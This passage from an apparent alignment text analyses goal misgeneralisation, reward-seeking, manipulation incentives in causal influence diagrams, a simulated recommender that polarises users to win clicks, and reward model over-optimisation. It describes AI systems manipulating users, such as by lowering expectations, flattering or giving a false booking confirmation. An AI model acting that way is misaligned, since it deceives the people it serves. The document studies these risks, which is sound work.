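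### The coin and the frog

The same behaviour can fit more than one target, and training may not reveal which one a system has learned. Lauro Langosco and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this with CoinRun, a video game where the player runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, and the agent learned to play well. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level, avoiding obstacles as skilfully as before. This is an example of goal misgeneralisation, in which a system keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them for a goal its developers did not intend.

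The researchers specified the reward correctly, and the agent earned it only for the coin. But running to the right earned exactly as much in every training level, as with the red doors in the maze example from Hubinger and colleagues, so someone who watched the agent play thousands of these levels would have seen nothing unusual. Placing the coin at random in a few percent of the training levels made the agent ignore it much less often. A few cases in which two targets conflict can therefore affect which one a model pursues more than any number of cases in which they agree.

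A second game in the same work is more like the case of approval. The agent earned reward by opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Keys were scarce in training, so it made sense to pick up every one. In new levels with more keys than chests, the agent kept collecting keys it had no use for. It had come to pursue keys, which were only a means to the reward. Being helpful is often a means to approval, and approval is a means to a high score, so an assistant could come to pursue any of the three.

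Philosophers encountered the same ambiguity when they asked what an animal's mental states are about. A frog snaps its tongue at any small dark thing that moves past it, whether a fly or a pellet. The brain state that triggers the snap could represent a fly, food, or a small dark moving thing. In the ponds where frogs evolved, these were nearly always the same, so natural selection favoured the snap whichever of the three is taken as its target. Jerry Fodor concluded that natural selection cannot settle which one the brain state represents. Ruth Millikan thought it could, and chose food, because snapping helps a frog survive only if it catches food. Karen Neander chose the small dark moving thing, because that is what the frog's visual system responds to.

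These answers imply different targets for an assistant. Training kept InstructGPT's habits because they earned high scores from the reward model, so on an approach like Millikan's, the habits might be about scoring well. On an approach like Neander's, they would be about whatever the model responds to when it writes, which might be a confident tone. For safety, though, what the assistant does when these targets differ, as they do for the frog when a pellet flies past, matters more than which one we call its target.

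The frog case contains another ambiguity, which philosophers call the problem of distal content. Cohen took the terms "distal" and "proximal" from this problem. A fly reflects light, the light forms an image in the frog's eye, and nerves carry a signal to the brain. The frog's state could be about any link in this chain. Ratings raise both problems. Accuracy and a confident tone often occur together, like flies and small dark things in the frog's pond, but varied examples can separate them fairly easily. The rater's approval, the recorded rating and the reward model's score form a chain, in which each normally depends on the one before. These links are harder to separate, because any correction developers make has to reach the model through the last one.

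### Which tendencies training spreads

Even when several targets are possible, training may favour some of them. The Price equation, from evolutionary biology, describes how a trait spreads because it occurs together with success. In its simplest form,

change in the average of z = Cov(w, z) / (average of w)

In this case z is 1 if an answer has the trait and 0 otherwise, and w is the factor by which training multiplies the answer's weight. The covariance, Cov, is positive if answers with the trait tend to gain more weight than others.

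Suppose that 40% of a model's answers are accurate and confident, 10% accurate and hesitant, 20% inaccurate and confident, and 30% inaccurate and hesitant. Raters reward only accuracy, and one round of training doubles the weight of accurate answers (w = 2) and leaves the rest unchanged (w = 1). The covariance between w and confidence is then 0.1 and the average of w is 1.5, so the share of confident answers rises by 0.1/1.5, or about 7 percentage points, from 60% to 67%. If training continued this way until every answer was accurate, 80% would be confident, even though raters did not reward confidence.

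*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes an experiment with a very simple policy. Reward depended on a hidden quality of each action, and the researchers varied the correlation between that quality and an unrewarded trait. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative. The trait could not spread if no available action displayed it.

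The target a model ends up pursuing therefore also depends on how it behaves before training. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses how common a behaviour is at the start, and how well it scores compared with the alternatives, to predict how it will change during training. The researchers fitted a single constant to one run, then compared their predictions with 318 training runs. They accurately predicted how much changes to the reward would suppress misbehaviour. Their equations also imply that reward rises only while different answers to the same prompt get different scores. If two targets always lead to equal scores, this process can't favour either one, and whichever tendency was more common at the start will probably remain so. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* also emphasises rich-get-richer effects, which make the outcome depend on the strategies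 a model begins with.

The variety of training tasks may also affect which target a model pursues. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The framework predicts that more varied training, with the same total computing power, favours strategies that work across environments (types of task and the way each is graded), such as seeking reward.

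The earlier toy model in *Physics of RL* shows how this could come about. It assumes that a model attempts each task either by reasoning about the grader or by using skills specific to that task. Either approach can eventually earn full reward, and each improves with practice. If reasoning about the grader works better at first, the model uses it more often until the task-specific skills catch up. When training covers many kinds of task, the model practices each specific skill less, so those skills take longer to catch up. It can practice reasoning about the grader on every task, provided that what it learns in one environment carries over to others.

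In a simplified example with invented numbers, training lasts 10,000 rounds, divided equally among the kinds of task. The model at first reasons about the grader in one attempt in a thousand, and the odds that it does so double every 50 rounds as long as this gives an advantage. The advantage ends once the model has practised each kind of task for 100 rounds.

| Kinds of task | Rounds with an advantage | Doublings | Final share of attempts that involve reasoning about the grader |
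|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 200 | 4 | 1.6% |
| 5 | 500 | 10 | 51% |
| 20 | 2,000 | 40 | almost 100% |

In the post's more detailed model, reward-seeking can become dominant even if it starts out very rare, provided training is varied enough. This requires reward-seeking to give an advantage on average and to carry over to new tasks at least as well as the specific skills do. The model also assumes that getting better at a task through reward-seeking does not improve the specific skills, or vice versa, which the post describes as probably unrealistic. Van der Weij and colleagues have since tested their framework on a range of models and training set-ups, so the general approach no longer depends on a toy model alone.

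Commenters on the post raised two further difficulties. First, reasoning about the grader takes effort, which may not be worthwhile if the model needs the specific skills anyway. Second, arithmetic is also useful across many tasks, and nobody would call it reward-seeking. Variety therefore favours general strategies, but not reward-seeking in particular. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* similarly argues that reward-seeking is only one of several simple motives that lead to behaviour training will reinforce. Trying to do what the user asked is also a general strategy, and it does worse than reward-seeking only in tasks where the grader rewards something else.

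### What favours each target

Features of the text are the simplest targets. A model can detect from its own words whether an answer sounds confident without representing the reader, much as the CoinRun agent could run to the right without tracking the coin. Narrow training favours such targets because the same features keep scoring well. They become less useful as tasks vary, since a brief, cheerful style suits a flight confirmation but not a letter of condolence.

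Approval, satisfaction, the recorded rating, the score and the outcome the user wanted are all useful across tasks, so which one a model pursues depends on the cases where they conflict, not on variety alone. In the failed booking, a rater who sees only the chat pushes the model towards looking successful, while one who can check the airline's records pushes it towards the outcome the user wanted. A model that learned to anticipate rules like the limit on waiting time would be closer to pursuing the recorded rating than the rater's approval. If such conflicts are rare in training, the result may depend mostly on the tendencies the model already had.

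A system also cannot pursue approval unless it can represent someone who approves. The CoinRun agent and a chess program have no concept of a rater, so approval cannot be their target, even if their developers like the results. Language models can represent raters because their training text describes contractors, thumbs-up buttons and reward models. They have more information about the user, who is present in the conversation and often reacts in the next message, than about a contractor who reads it later. This makes the user's satisfaction easier to pursue than the contractor's approval, although a model may learn what contractors tend to reward without representing contractors.

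Premise 3 is therefore false as a general rule, because a model does not necessarily learn to pursue what its ratings measure. There is still a serious possibility that a general assistant will learn to pursue approval, because it trains on varied tasks, already has a detailed understanding of people, and sometimes earns its best ratings by giving them a false impression.

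## Objectives that concern a person's mind but stay within a task

According to Premise 4, an assistant that learns to pursue its user's approval has reason to act beyond its assigned task, because approval is a fact about the outside world. This is false as a rule about all outside facts. The self-driving car's objective concerned the outside world but ended when the car arrived at the station. Premise 4 could still be true of objectives that concern minds, because minds are easier to influence than a station's location and still exist after the task ends.

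### What an objective is about and how far it reaches

An objective's reference is whatever it is about, such as a car's position or a person's approval. Its scope is how much of the world, and how much of the future, can affect the score. Reference and scope vary independently. Minsky's chess program has an objective about a board game but could still use up every resource within reach. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) calls goals broadly scoped if they extend over long periods, large scales or many kinds of task. A goal about someone's state of mind need not be broad in any of these ways.

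To limit a goal about a person's mental state to a task, developers have to decide whose state counts, when it counts, and how the system may change it.

The narrowest objective of this kind is that one user approves of one answer when reading it. Once the user has read the answer, nothing the assistant does can raise the score, so it gains nothing by acquiring resources or preventing a shutdown after that. But the objective doesn't restrict how the assistant gets the approval. An assistant that can send email could ask the user's friends to praise it beforehand, or it could delay the answer until the user's calendar suggests a good mood. The objective is task-scoped only if it counts just the approval that results from the answer, or if the assistant can do nothing except write the answer.

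The objective "this user is satisfied next month" also concerns one person, but other events during the month can change the score. An assistant that had booked a flight would have reason to keep running, to check on the user, and perhaps to hide the news that the fare had fallen. The one-month horizon fits the task if the user asked for a month of marathon coaching, but it extends well past the end of the task if the user only asked why bread dough has to rest.

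The objective "people in general are satisfied" has no limit on which people or what period it covers, so it gives an assistant reason to influence even people who have never used it, and to keep doing so indefinitely. It could be task-scoped only if the assigned task were equally broad.

An early deadline makes an objective easier to contain but also easier to meet with a lie, so the narrowest objective isn't the best in every respect. In the failed booking, the false confirmation ranked first for satisfaction when the chat ended but last on the wedding day.

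### Whose judgement counts when a person changes

Naming one person may not settle whose judgement counts, because people change their minds. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical user, Alice, who asks an assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order fast food. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction might find that soothing her worries about health works better than encouraging good habits. Alice would end up truly satisfied, although her earlier self might be horrified.

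To analyse such cases, Carroll and colleagues model a person as having a state, θ, that can change and that includes any preferences, beliefs and emotions that affect their judgement. R_θ is the score the person would give to one step of an interaction while in state θ. The total score over several steps then depends on which θ is used to score each step.

Their main example is Bob, who dislikes conspiracy theories. The first time a system shows him one, he scores it at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he scores each later one at 100. Doing nothing lets him return to his original state. Four possible objectives give the system different incentives:

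| Objective | Who judges each step | What it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Bob as he is at that step | Showing conspiracy theories, if there are at least three steps |
| Final | Bob as he is at the end | Showing them, even if there is only one step |
| Initial | Bob as he was at the start | Not showing them |
| Myopic | Bob as he is now, ignoring later steps | Not showing them |

The initial objective looks safest in this table only because Bob starts out with views that most readers will share. If he had started as a conspiracy theorist, the same objective would favour keeping him one, and winning him back if he lost interest. The initial objective can also make people unhappy. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. An assistant that served only his original ambition would make him a poet and keep him one.

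Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives of this kind. Each either rewards some undesirable influence or is so cautious that doing nothing is often the only policy it allows. Carroll and colleagues liken standard RLHF to both the final and the myopic objectives. It resembles the final one because raters judge an answer after reading it, when it has already affected them.

### Causal influence diagrams

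Whether an objective rewards changing someone's mind depends on how the system's choices lead to its score. Researchers map this with a causal influence diagram, a drawing of a decision problem made of labelled points, called nodes, and arrows between them. There are three kinds of node:

- A decision node, drawn as a square, is something the system chooses.
- A utility node, drawn as a diamond, is something the system is trying to make as large as possible. If there are several, their values are added together.
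- Every other variable that matters gets an ordinary node, drawn as a circle.

An arrow from one node to another normally means that the first directly affects the second. An arrow into a decision node instead means that the first node's value is available to the system when it makes the decision. Arrows never form a loop, and none lead out of a utility node. A directed path is any route that follows the arrows.

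*Incentives from a causal perspective*, by Everitt, Fox and colleagues, uses the example of Mr Jones, who is deciding whether to water his lawn. The decision node is the sprinkler and the utility node is how green the grass becomes. Arrows lead from the sprinkler and the weather to the grass. The weather also affects the forecast, which Jones reads before deciding. Jones would benefit from controlling the weather, since a directed path leads from it to the grass, but he can't control it because no path leads from the sprinkler to the weather.

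### The instrumental control incentive

A system has an instrumental control incentive on a variable if it can raise or lower its utility by influencing that variable. Tom Everitt, Ryan Carey and others introduced the term in *Agent Incentives* (2021). *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the work, explains why both the ability to influence a variable and the usefulness of doing so matter. A chess program would always benefit from its opponent's immediate resignation, but if no move can bring that about, the benefit doesn't help us predict how the program will play.

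The exact definition compares what happens under the system's best policy with something that could not happen in reality. Let U be the utility, X the variable in question, and o what the system observes before deciding. For some alternative decision d, let X_d be the value that X would have taken if the system had chosen d. There is an instrumental control incentive on X if, under every optimal policy, some d and some possible o give

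E[ U with X set to X_d | o ] ≠ E[ U | o ]

where E is the expected value. On the left, X behaves as if the system had chosen d, while everything else follows from what it actually chose.

Carey and colleagues illustrate this with a lecturer who wants students to do well in a test and is deciding whether to put a lecture online. If keeping it offline is best, the test is to imagine that the lecture stays offline but attendance falls to what it would have been with the lecture online. If the expected test results change, the decision affects them at least partly through attendance, and there is an incentive on attendance. There is no such incentive on student illness, which affects the results but does not depend on the decision. Everitt and colleagues describe the same comparison as giving the system two copies of its decision, one that acts only through X and one that acts through everything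 else. The incentive exists if changing the first copy changes the utility.

For diagrams with a single decision there is a simple test. A diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on X exactly when a directed path runs from the decision through X to a utility node:

decision → … → X → … → utility

The proof has two halves. If no such path exists, the decision cannot affect utility through X, so the two sides of the definition are always equal. If such a path does exist, we can construct an example where the incentive is present. Let the decision be 0 or 1, and let each variable along the path copy the one before it, so that choosing 1 gives a utility of 1. Setting X to the value it would have had under the other choice then reduces the utility from 1 to 0.

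Saying that a diagram "admits" an incentive means only that some numbers would produce it, whereas a missing path rules it out whatever the numbers are. As Everitt and colleagues acknowledge, this kind of analysis cannot measure how strong an incentive is. It also describes what would serve a given objective, and a trained model may have a different objective from the one its developers drew in the diagram, as the discussion of premise 3 showed.

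A task-scoped objective removes a system's reasons to affect things outside the task, but the system may still affect them as a side effect. In *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, Carey (2024) distinguishes such side effects from influence that helps a system achieve its objective. For example, a recommender might favour persuasive videos because users already like clicking on them, and change users' opinions without gaining anything from the change. Carey calls the broader category, which includes both kinds of influence, an impact incentive. A causal diagram admits an impact incentive on a variable whenever both the variable and the utility are downstream of the decision, even if the variable has no effect on the utility. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) shows that intention, by contrast, has the same path test as the instrumental control incentive.

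### From clicks to satisfaction

The best-known application of the test is to a system that recommends posts on social media. Its decision is which posts to show, and its utility is the number of clicks. The user's original opinions affect the clicks, and so do the opinions the user holds after seeing the posts. There are two paths from decision to utility:

posts → clicks

posts → influenced opinions → clicks

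The first path is the intended one. Because of the second, the diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on the user's opinions. Carey gives the example that a more emotional user's clicks may be easier to predict, so posts that stir up strong emotions could lead to more clicks later. There is no such incentive on the user's original opinions, because the system can't change what the user thought before seeing the posts. One proposed remedy is to replace real clicks with predicted ones.

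An assistant scored on satisfaction has a diagram of the same shape. Its reply is the decision, and the user's satisfaction is the utility. Good advice in the reply makes the user more satisfied. But satisfaction also depends on what the user expected, and the reply can change that too:

reply → quality of the advice → satisfaction

reply → expectations → satisfaction

Suppose a user asks why their loaf came out dense, and the assistant has room for 200 words. With invented numbers, let q be the quality of the advice and e the quality the user has come to expect, each on a scale from 0 to 10. The user's satisfaction is

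s = q + k(q − e)

where k measures how much it matters that the advice is better or worse than expected. The user starts with e = 8, and k is 0.5. If the assistant spends all 200 words on advice, the quality is 7, slightly below expectations, and satisfaction is 7 + 0.5 × (7 − 8) = 6.5.

Alternatively, the assistant could begin by claiming that dense loaves are hard to diagnose and that most advice fails. This lowers expectations to 4. The warning uses up some of the words, so the advice is shorter and its quality falls to 6. Satisfaction is now 6 + 0.5 × (6 − 4) = 7, so the user is happier even though the advice is worse.

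In general, lowering expectations pays if

k × (fall in expectations) > (1 + k) × (loss of quality)

which in this case means that k must be greater than one third. If k were 0, the user would judge the advice on its quality alone. The arrow from expectations to satisfaction would disappear from the diagram, and the incentive would disappear with it.

The best reply includes the warning and scores 7. If we keep that reply's advice but return expectations to 8, their level without the warning, the score falls to 6 + 0.5 × (6 − 8) = 5. Because the score changes, the assistant has an instrumental control incentive on the user's expectations under the formal definition. It also has one on the quality of its advice, which is what the developers wanted.

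The diagram is the same whether or not the warning is true. If dense loaves are hard to diagnose, the user is better off knowing that, and honesty also earns the assistant half a point. Carroll and colleagues similarly observe that, with the same numbers but a different story, changing Bob so that he enjoys what he used to dislike can seem good. To separate honest persuasion from manipulation, an objective would have to specify which means are acceptable, and neither the score nor the arrows contain that information.

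### A recommender that polarises its users

If a system can affect its reward by changing the user's opinions, manipulation could raise that reward, but the system might not find this strategy in training. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023) used a simulation to test whether one would in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*. They define user tampering as changing a user's opinions to win more engagement later. Tampering is *learnable* if it would raise the system's expected reward. A system *exploits* it if, in at least one situation, it makes a different recommendation from the one it would have learned to make if recommendations never changed anyone's preferences.

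In each run, the recommender showed a simulated user 30 political posts, one at a time, from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source. It received a reward of 1 for each click. The simulation gave each user a hidden probability of clicking on posts from each source:

| User | Left-wing | Centrist | Right-wing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Moderate left | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
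| Centrist | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Moderate right | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.3 |
| Strong right | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, left-wing users became more likely to click on left-wing posts each time they saw a right-wing one, and right-wing users became more likely to click on right-wing posts each time they saw a left-wing one. They based this on research suggesting that people who see a lot of content from the other side can become more polarised. The simulation multiplied the click probability by a random factor with an average above 1 and capped the result at 0.75. The paper doesn't give the average. Centrist users' click probabilities did not change.

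The recommender did not have access to these probabilities, only to the number of posts it had shown from each source and the number the user had clicked on. It used Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the total future reward of each available action. Kasirzadeh and Evans chose a simple version that provably approaches the best policy, because a more complex one might have settled on a harmless policy without finding the one with higher reward.

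They then ran the trained recommender 10,000 times with each user. With left-wing users, it mostly spent the first quarter of the run on centrist and left-wing posts, apparently to identify the type of user. In the second quarter it mainly showed right-wing posts, which these users rarely clicked on. For the second half it switched to left-wing posts, which they now clicked on more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It could not polarise centrists, and it followed their existing preferences. The same three phases appeared with users who were not included in its training.

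Showing right-wing posts to a left-wing user can increase total clicks. Suppose the recommender already knows that the user is strongly left-wing, and that each right-wing post multiplies the probability of a left-wing click by 1.1. Showing only left-wing posts earns 30 × 0.4 = 12 clicks on average. Showing seven right-wing posts first would raise the probability to its 0.75 ceiling, for a total of 7 × 0.1 + 23 × 0.75, or about 18 clicks. The strategy increases clicks only if there are at least nine posts to show. With fewer, each right-wing post would lose more clicks than it later gained.

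Kasirzadeh and Evans also tested a crude policy that recommended at random for the first third of the run and then stuck to whichever source had done best. It earned similar rewards. They find this worrying, because training repeatedly led to the manipulative policy even though a less manipulative one did about as well. But about three of the crude policy's ten random posts would have come from the opposing side and polarised the user a little too, which weakens the comparison. The researchers did not report the rewards of a policy that avoided polarising anyone.

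The simulation is strong evidence that a system can learn by trial and error to increase clicks by changing a user's opinions, without being told that opinions exist. It is much weaker evidence about real users, because the researchers built the polarising effect into the simulation, and they themselves describe the environment as highly abstracted. Unlike Cohen's agent, which holds a sheet of paper in front of the camera, the recommender did not interfere with its reward signal. The clicks were real, and so was the users' increased interest. An assistant that manipulated people into being satisfied would also fully meet its objective.

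### What a short horizon leaves in place

The recommender needed at least nine posts for its strategy to work, which suggests an easy defence of task-scoped approval. If the objective ends with the current answer, an assistant has no later rewards to gain from changing the user, but the baking example shows that an incentive can remain within that answer. Suppose the user asks ten questions and expectations, once lowered, stay at 4. An assistant whose objective covers all ten answers can give the warning once and then use all 200 words for advice each time. It scores 7 for the first answer and 7 + 0.5 × (7 − 4) = 8.5 for each of the others, a total of 83.5, compared with 65 without the warning. If the objective ends after one answer, the gain falls from 18.5 points to half a point, which is still enough to make the warning the better choice.

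A more elaborate warning might take up enough space to lower the first answer's quality to 5. The first answer then scores only 5.5, so an assistant that counts only that answer's score would not give this warning. One that counts two answers would, because 5.5 + 8.5 is more than 6.5 + 6.5. A short horizon therefore removes the kinds of manipulation that lower the score at first and raise it later. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for a person with two possible states who cannot change back. If the average real-time score after the change is higher than the best average without it, causing the change gives a higher total score once the horizon is long enough, however much it lowers the score at first. Short horizons also rule out any influence that takes more steps than the horizon includes.

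Some manipulation works immediately, and a short horizon can encourage it. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which earns a click now but makes users trust later recommendations less. A system that counts only the next click will choose clickbait, but a longer horizon will lead it to avoid clickbait. This was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. Carroll and colleagues conclude that no choice of horizon is guaranteed to remove every incentive to influence people. Flattery and false confidence are probably like clickbait, because they please the reader at once and do harm later.

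It can also be hard to tell how long a system's horizon is. Carey discusses a system that, like the simulated recommender, learns to estimate the future reward of each action and picks the action with the highest estimate. If we draw it as an agent that seeks reward, the diagram has an instrumental control incentive on the next state of the world. If we draw it as an agent that seeks only the highest estimate now, the next state is a side effect. The system behaves the same way in both cases. An assistant scored on one reply at a time may raise the same problem if the score predicts something later. Meta's researchers chose heart reactions partly because hearts correlated with users returning, so a model that earned more hearts for single messages could also be learning what brings people back the following week.

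The most serious difficulty for task-scoped approval is that a user who judges an answer after reading it has already been influenced by it. The final objective therefore favours showing Bob a conspiracy theory even if the interaction lasts a single step, because by the time Bob gives the score he has become a conspiracy theorist. Ending the interaction sooner does not help, because the influence comes before the judgement. The assistant doesn't have to do anything outside its task either, since writing the answer is the task.

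Premise 4 is therefore false, even for objectives about minds. An assistant with the objective "this user approves of this answer when reading it" may have no reason to acquire resources, resist shutdown or contact anyone else, provided that only approval won through the answer counts. It still has reason to mislead the user whenever a misleading answer would please them more. The effects on the user can also last much longer than the objective. A user who reads that most advice on dense loaves fails may give up baking, although the assistant gains nothing from that after receiving its rating.

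## Stored and live human feedback

An answer about dense loaves has already influenced the user by the time they rate it. But in much of an assistant's training, no user reads the answers. For example, only a fixed reward model scored the answers that InstructGPT's policy wrote in training. Training on a fixed reward model, or on a fixed set of past ratings, uses stored feedback. With live feedback, the people a model talks to supply the ratings for its next round of training. If stored feedback cuts the link between the reward and anyone's actual state of mind, influencing people can't increase a model's reward in training.

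### Rewards that no one's mind can change

Once the labellers have finished, the score r(x, y) depends only on the text of the prompt and the answer. An answer that scores 1.2 would score 1.2 whether it delighted its readers, bored them or never had any. The path from decision to utility is simply

reply → score

and there is no person on it. The policy therefore has no instrumental control incentive on anyone's mind, meaning that it cannot raise its score by changing what someone thinks.

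Carey and colleagues proposed a remedy of this kind for the social media recommender. They would reward the system for the clicks a model predicts from the user's original opinions, so that changes in those opinions no longer affect the reward.

In the earlier example of a strongly left-wing user, the recommender raised the total from 12 clicks to about 18 by first showing seven right-wing posts, which polarised the user. If the reward is the number of clicks predicted from the user's original opinions, this strategy earns only 7 × 0.1 + 23 × 0.4 = 9.9, so the recommender does better by not polarising the user.

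Carey and colleagues added the condition that the predictions must not include the effect of changed opinions. They suggested using a model that treats posts as independent, or fitting the model to data from users who each saw only one post. This suits a recommender, because people usually decide whether to click before they have read much, but it helps less with an assistant, because people rate an answer after reading it. Even if each rater saw only one answer, the ratings would include that answer's effect on the rater. In the baking example, a warning that most advice fails raised satisfaction within a single reply. A reward model that accurately learned such ratings would give the warning a higher score, even when nobody was reading.

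### Whether training responds to people's minds

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) raises a more general objection. It defines agents as systems that would behave differently if their actions had different effects on the world. For example, a company is an agent if it would change its prices on learning that its customers had become more price-sensitive. A rock that is exactly the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

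Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, and the floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose only 75% of the time. If it chooses right, it finds the cheese with probability

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7

and if it chooses left, with probability 0.3. Now suppose someone changes the probability that the cheese is on the right to 0.1. A mouse that has had time to learn this will go left. The switch shows that it had been going right because of the cheese and not out of a fixed habit.

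Kenton and colleagues apply the same test to the recommender that is rewarded for predicted clicks. In practice, engineers would fit the predictor to records of past users' behaviour. If those users had reacted differently to the posts they saw, the records, the predictor and the trained recommender's choices would all have been different. The recommender's behaviour therefore depends on how its posts influence people, which Kenton and colleagues interpret as goal-directed influence. An ordinary causal influence diagram does not show this dependence because it looks the same regardless of where the predictor came from. They conclude that such diagrams are reliable only if the rules governing everything except the decisions are independent of one another. They also acknowledge that the researchers who had called the design safe were probably thinking of another way to obtain the predictions.

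This raises the question of which system is the agent. Kenton and colleagues consider a thermostat whose heater someone has rewired to cool the room. The thermostat still turns the heater on when the room is cold, so on their definition it is not an agent. But designers who knew about the rewiring would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Similarly, a frozen policy will usually behave the same way if its actions start to have different effects, but training under the new conditions would have produced a different policy. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the training process as an agent, but usually not the frozen policy.

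The objection refutes the claim that stored feedback makes training independent of people's minds. A reward model is a record of what pleased its raters, including any answers that pleased them by misleading them. But the record ends when the ratings do, so if readers later tire of warnings about bad advice, a policy trained on the old reward model will keep giving those warnings. A score for one answer also doesn't reward changing a user in ways that would lead to higher ratings in later conversations. Stored feedback thus removes the reward for long-term influence but keeps the reward for influence that worked on raters within a single answer.

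The conclusion about frozen policies is also less certain for language models. Kenton and colleagues point out that people are easy to recognise as agents because we can tell them that an action now has a different effect. We can tell an assistant too, and it adapts to the user without any change to its parameters. If a user mentions that resubmitting a payment form will charge them twice, the assistant will probably stop resubmitting it, and if they say they hate reassurance, it will probably offer less.

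An assistant could therefore learn from stored feedback to pursue its reader's approval, even though the reader would be imaginary until the assistant was released. In training, it would earn the same rewards as an assistant that pursued the score, provided that the score matched what such a reader would think. A fixed reward model ensures that influencing an actual person earns nothing in training, but it does not determine what the trained assistant will pursue.

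### When the score and approval come apart

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that optimising a fixed reward model almost always raises that model's own score, but does not always lead to answers that people prefer. Researchers call this over-optimisation. Lambert, in *Over Optimization*, distinguishes it from overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and does worse on new ones. An over-optimised model scores higher on new prompts too, but the score is an imperfect measure of what people prefer.

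Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) of OpenAI measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human ratings are expensive, they used a large reward model from the InstructGPT project as a "gold" standard in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of its choices between pairs of answers, then optimised policies against the smaller models and tracked how the gold model scored the results.

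Some policies learned by reinforcement learning. Others used best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. To measure how far either method had moved a policy from its starting point, Gao and colleagues used the KL divergence, which is the average of the logarithm in InstructGPT's penalty term. If d is the square root of this divergence, the gain in gold score was approximately

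d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling

d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning

where α and β depend on the reward model. In both cases the gold score first rises and then falls, while the small model's own score keeps rising.

For example, suppose α is 1 and β is 0.2. With best-of-n sampling, the gold score peaks at d = 2.5, with a gain of 1.25, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 1,400 answers. Choosing the best of 60,000, over 40 times as many, gives a gain of only 1.16. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and the formula then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

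Larger reward models and more comparisons led to better gold scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons a reward model was hardly better than chance. The penalty for moving away from the starting model had only the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early, although Gao and colleagues cautioned that this result might depend on their settings.

Random errors in the score cannot fully explain the decline. If a score is the sum of true quality and independent noise, and both follow bell curves with the same spread, an answer that scores 2 points above average will on average be only 1 point better, but higher-scoring answers will still tend to be better. For the gold score to fall, the highest-scoring answers must have something else wrong with them. Lambert's examples include long, confident answers that are no more helpful, and rare words that happen to raise the score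 when repeated.

These results concern a model's approval, not people's. Lambert also describes an Anthropic experiment that comes somewhat closer to testing people's approval. The researchers split a set of preference data in half, trained a reward model on each half, and optimised a policy against one of the two models. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains on that model no longer carried over to the other.

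More recent work shows how little extra optimisation a larger stock of ratings can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, prove that the average gain in true quality cannot exceed

σ √( 2 × min{ K, ln(1 + 2pM) } )

In this formula, σ is the spread of true quality among possible answers, K is the KL divergence the policy is allowed, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. M comparisons cover at most 2M different answers and give no information about the rest. Choosing from a larger set helps, but the best of many random draws improves very slowly as more are added.

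If p is 1, the gain is at most 3.9σ with a thousand comparisons and 5.4σ with a million, so a thousand times as much data raises the limit by only 38%. If K is 5, the limit is 3.2σ with either amount of data. Aouad and colleagues also tested how performance grows with the amount of data, using up to 300,000 comparisons from a gold model with 70 billion parameters. Their scaling law explained 97% to 99% of the variation, but again no people judged the answers.

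Over-optimisation probably also affects which target a policy learns. Early in training, the answers that people would like are mostly the ones that the reward model scores highly. After human approval peaks, this is no longer true, so a policy that had begun to pursue its readers' approval would receive less reward than one that pursued the score itself, or the features of text that raise it. Heavy training on a fixed reward model may therefore weaken an approval target, but it would also produce answers that people don't like.

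### Refreshing the reward model

Developers can correct a reward model by collecting new ratings, which brings the score closer to what people think. It also means that people's current reactions affect the reward again. The main sources of reward differ in how quickly this happens:

| Source of reward | When a change in people's reactions affects it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed reward model | Never | Over-optimisation |
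| Refreshed reward model | At the next refresh | New ratings may reflect the influence of earlier versions |
| Live user feedback | In the next round of training | Users reward what pleases them at the time |
| Automated graders and answer checks | Only if developers revise the grader or check | Checks cover few tasks, and graders can share people's biases |

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) is Meta's unusually detailed account of refreshing a reward model. It describes 15 successive versions of a model that plays characters in social chats on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The stated goal was to increase engagement, meaning how regularly and how much people used the characters. Trained annotators compared possible replies, and the main reward model learned from their choices. The team added recent conversations and comparisons for each new version.

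Reward models went out of date within weeks. One trained on data up to September 2024 correctly predicted only 50% to 51% of annotators' comparisons during live chats in the next three batches, about the same as guessing. Adding the December data raised accuracy on that month's chats from 55% to 67%. Training on prompts from conversations with the latest version, instead of earlier ones, increased active users' engagement by 10.6%.

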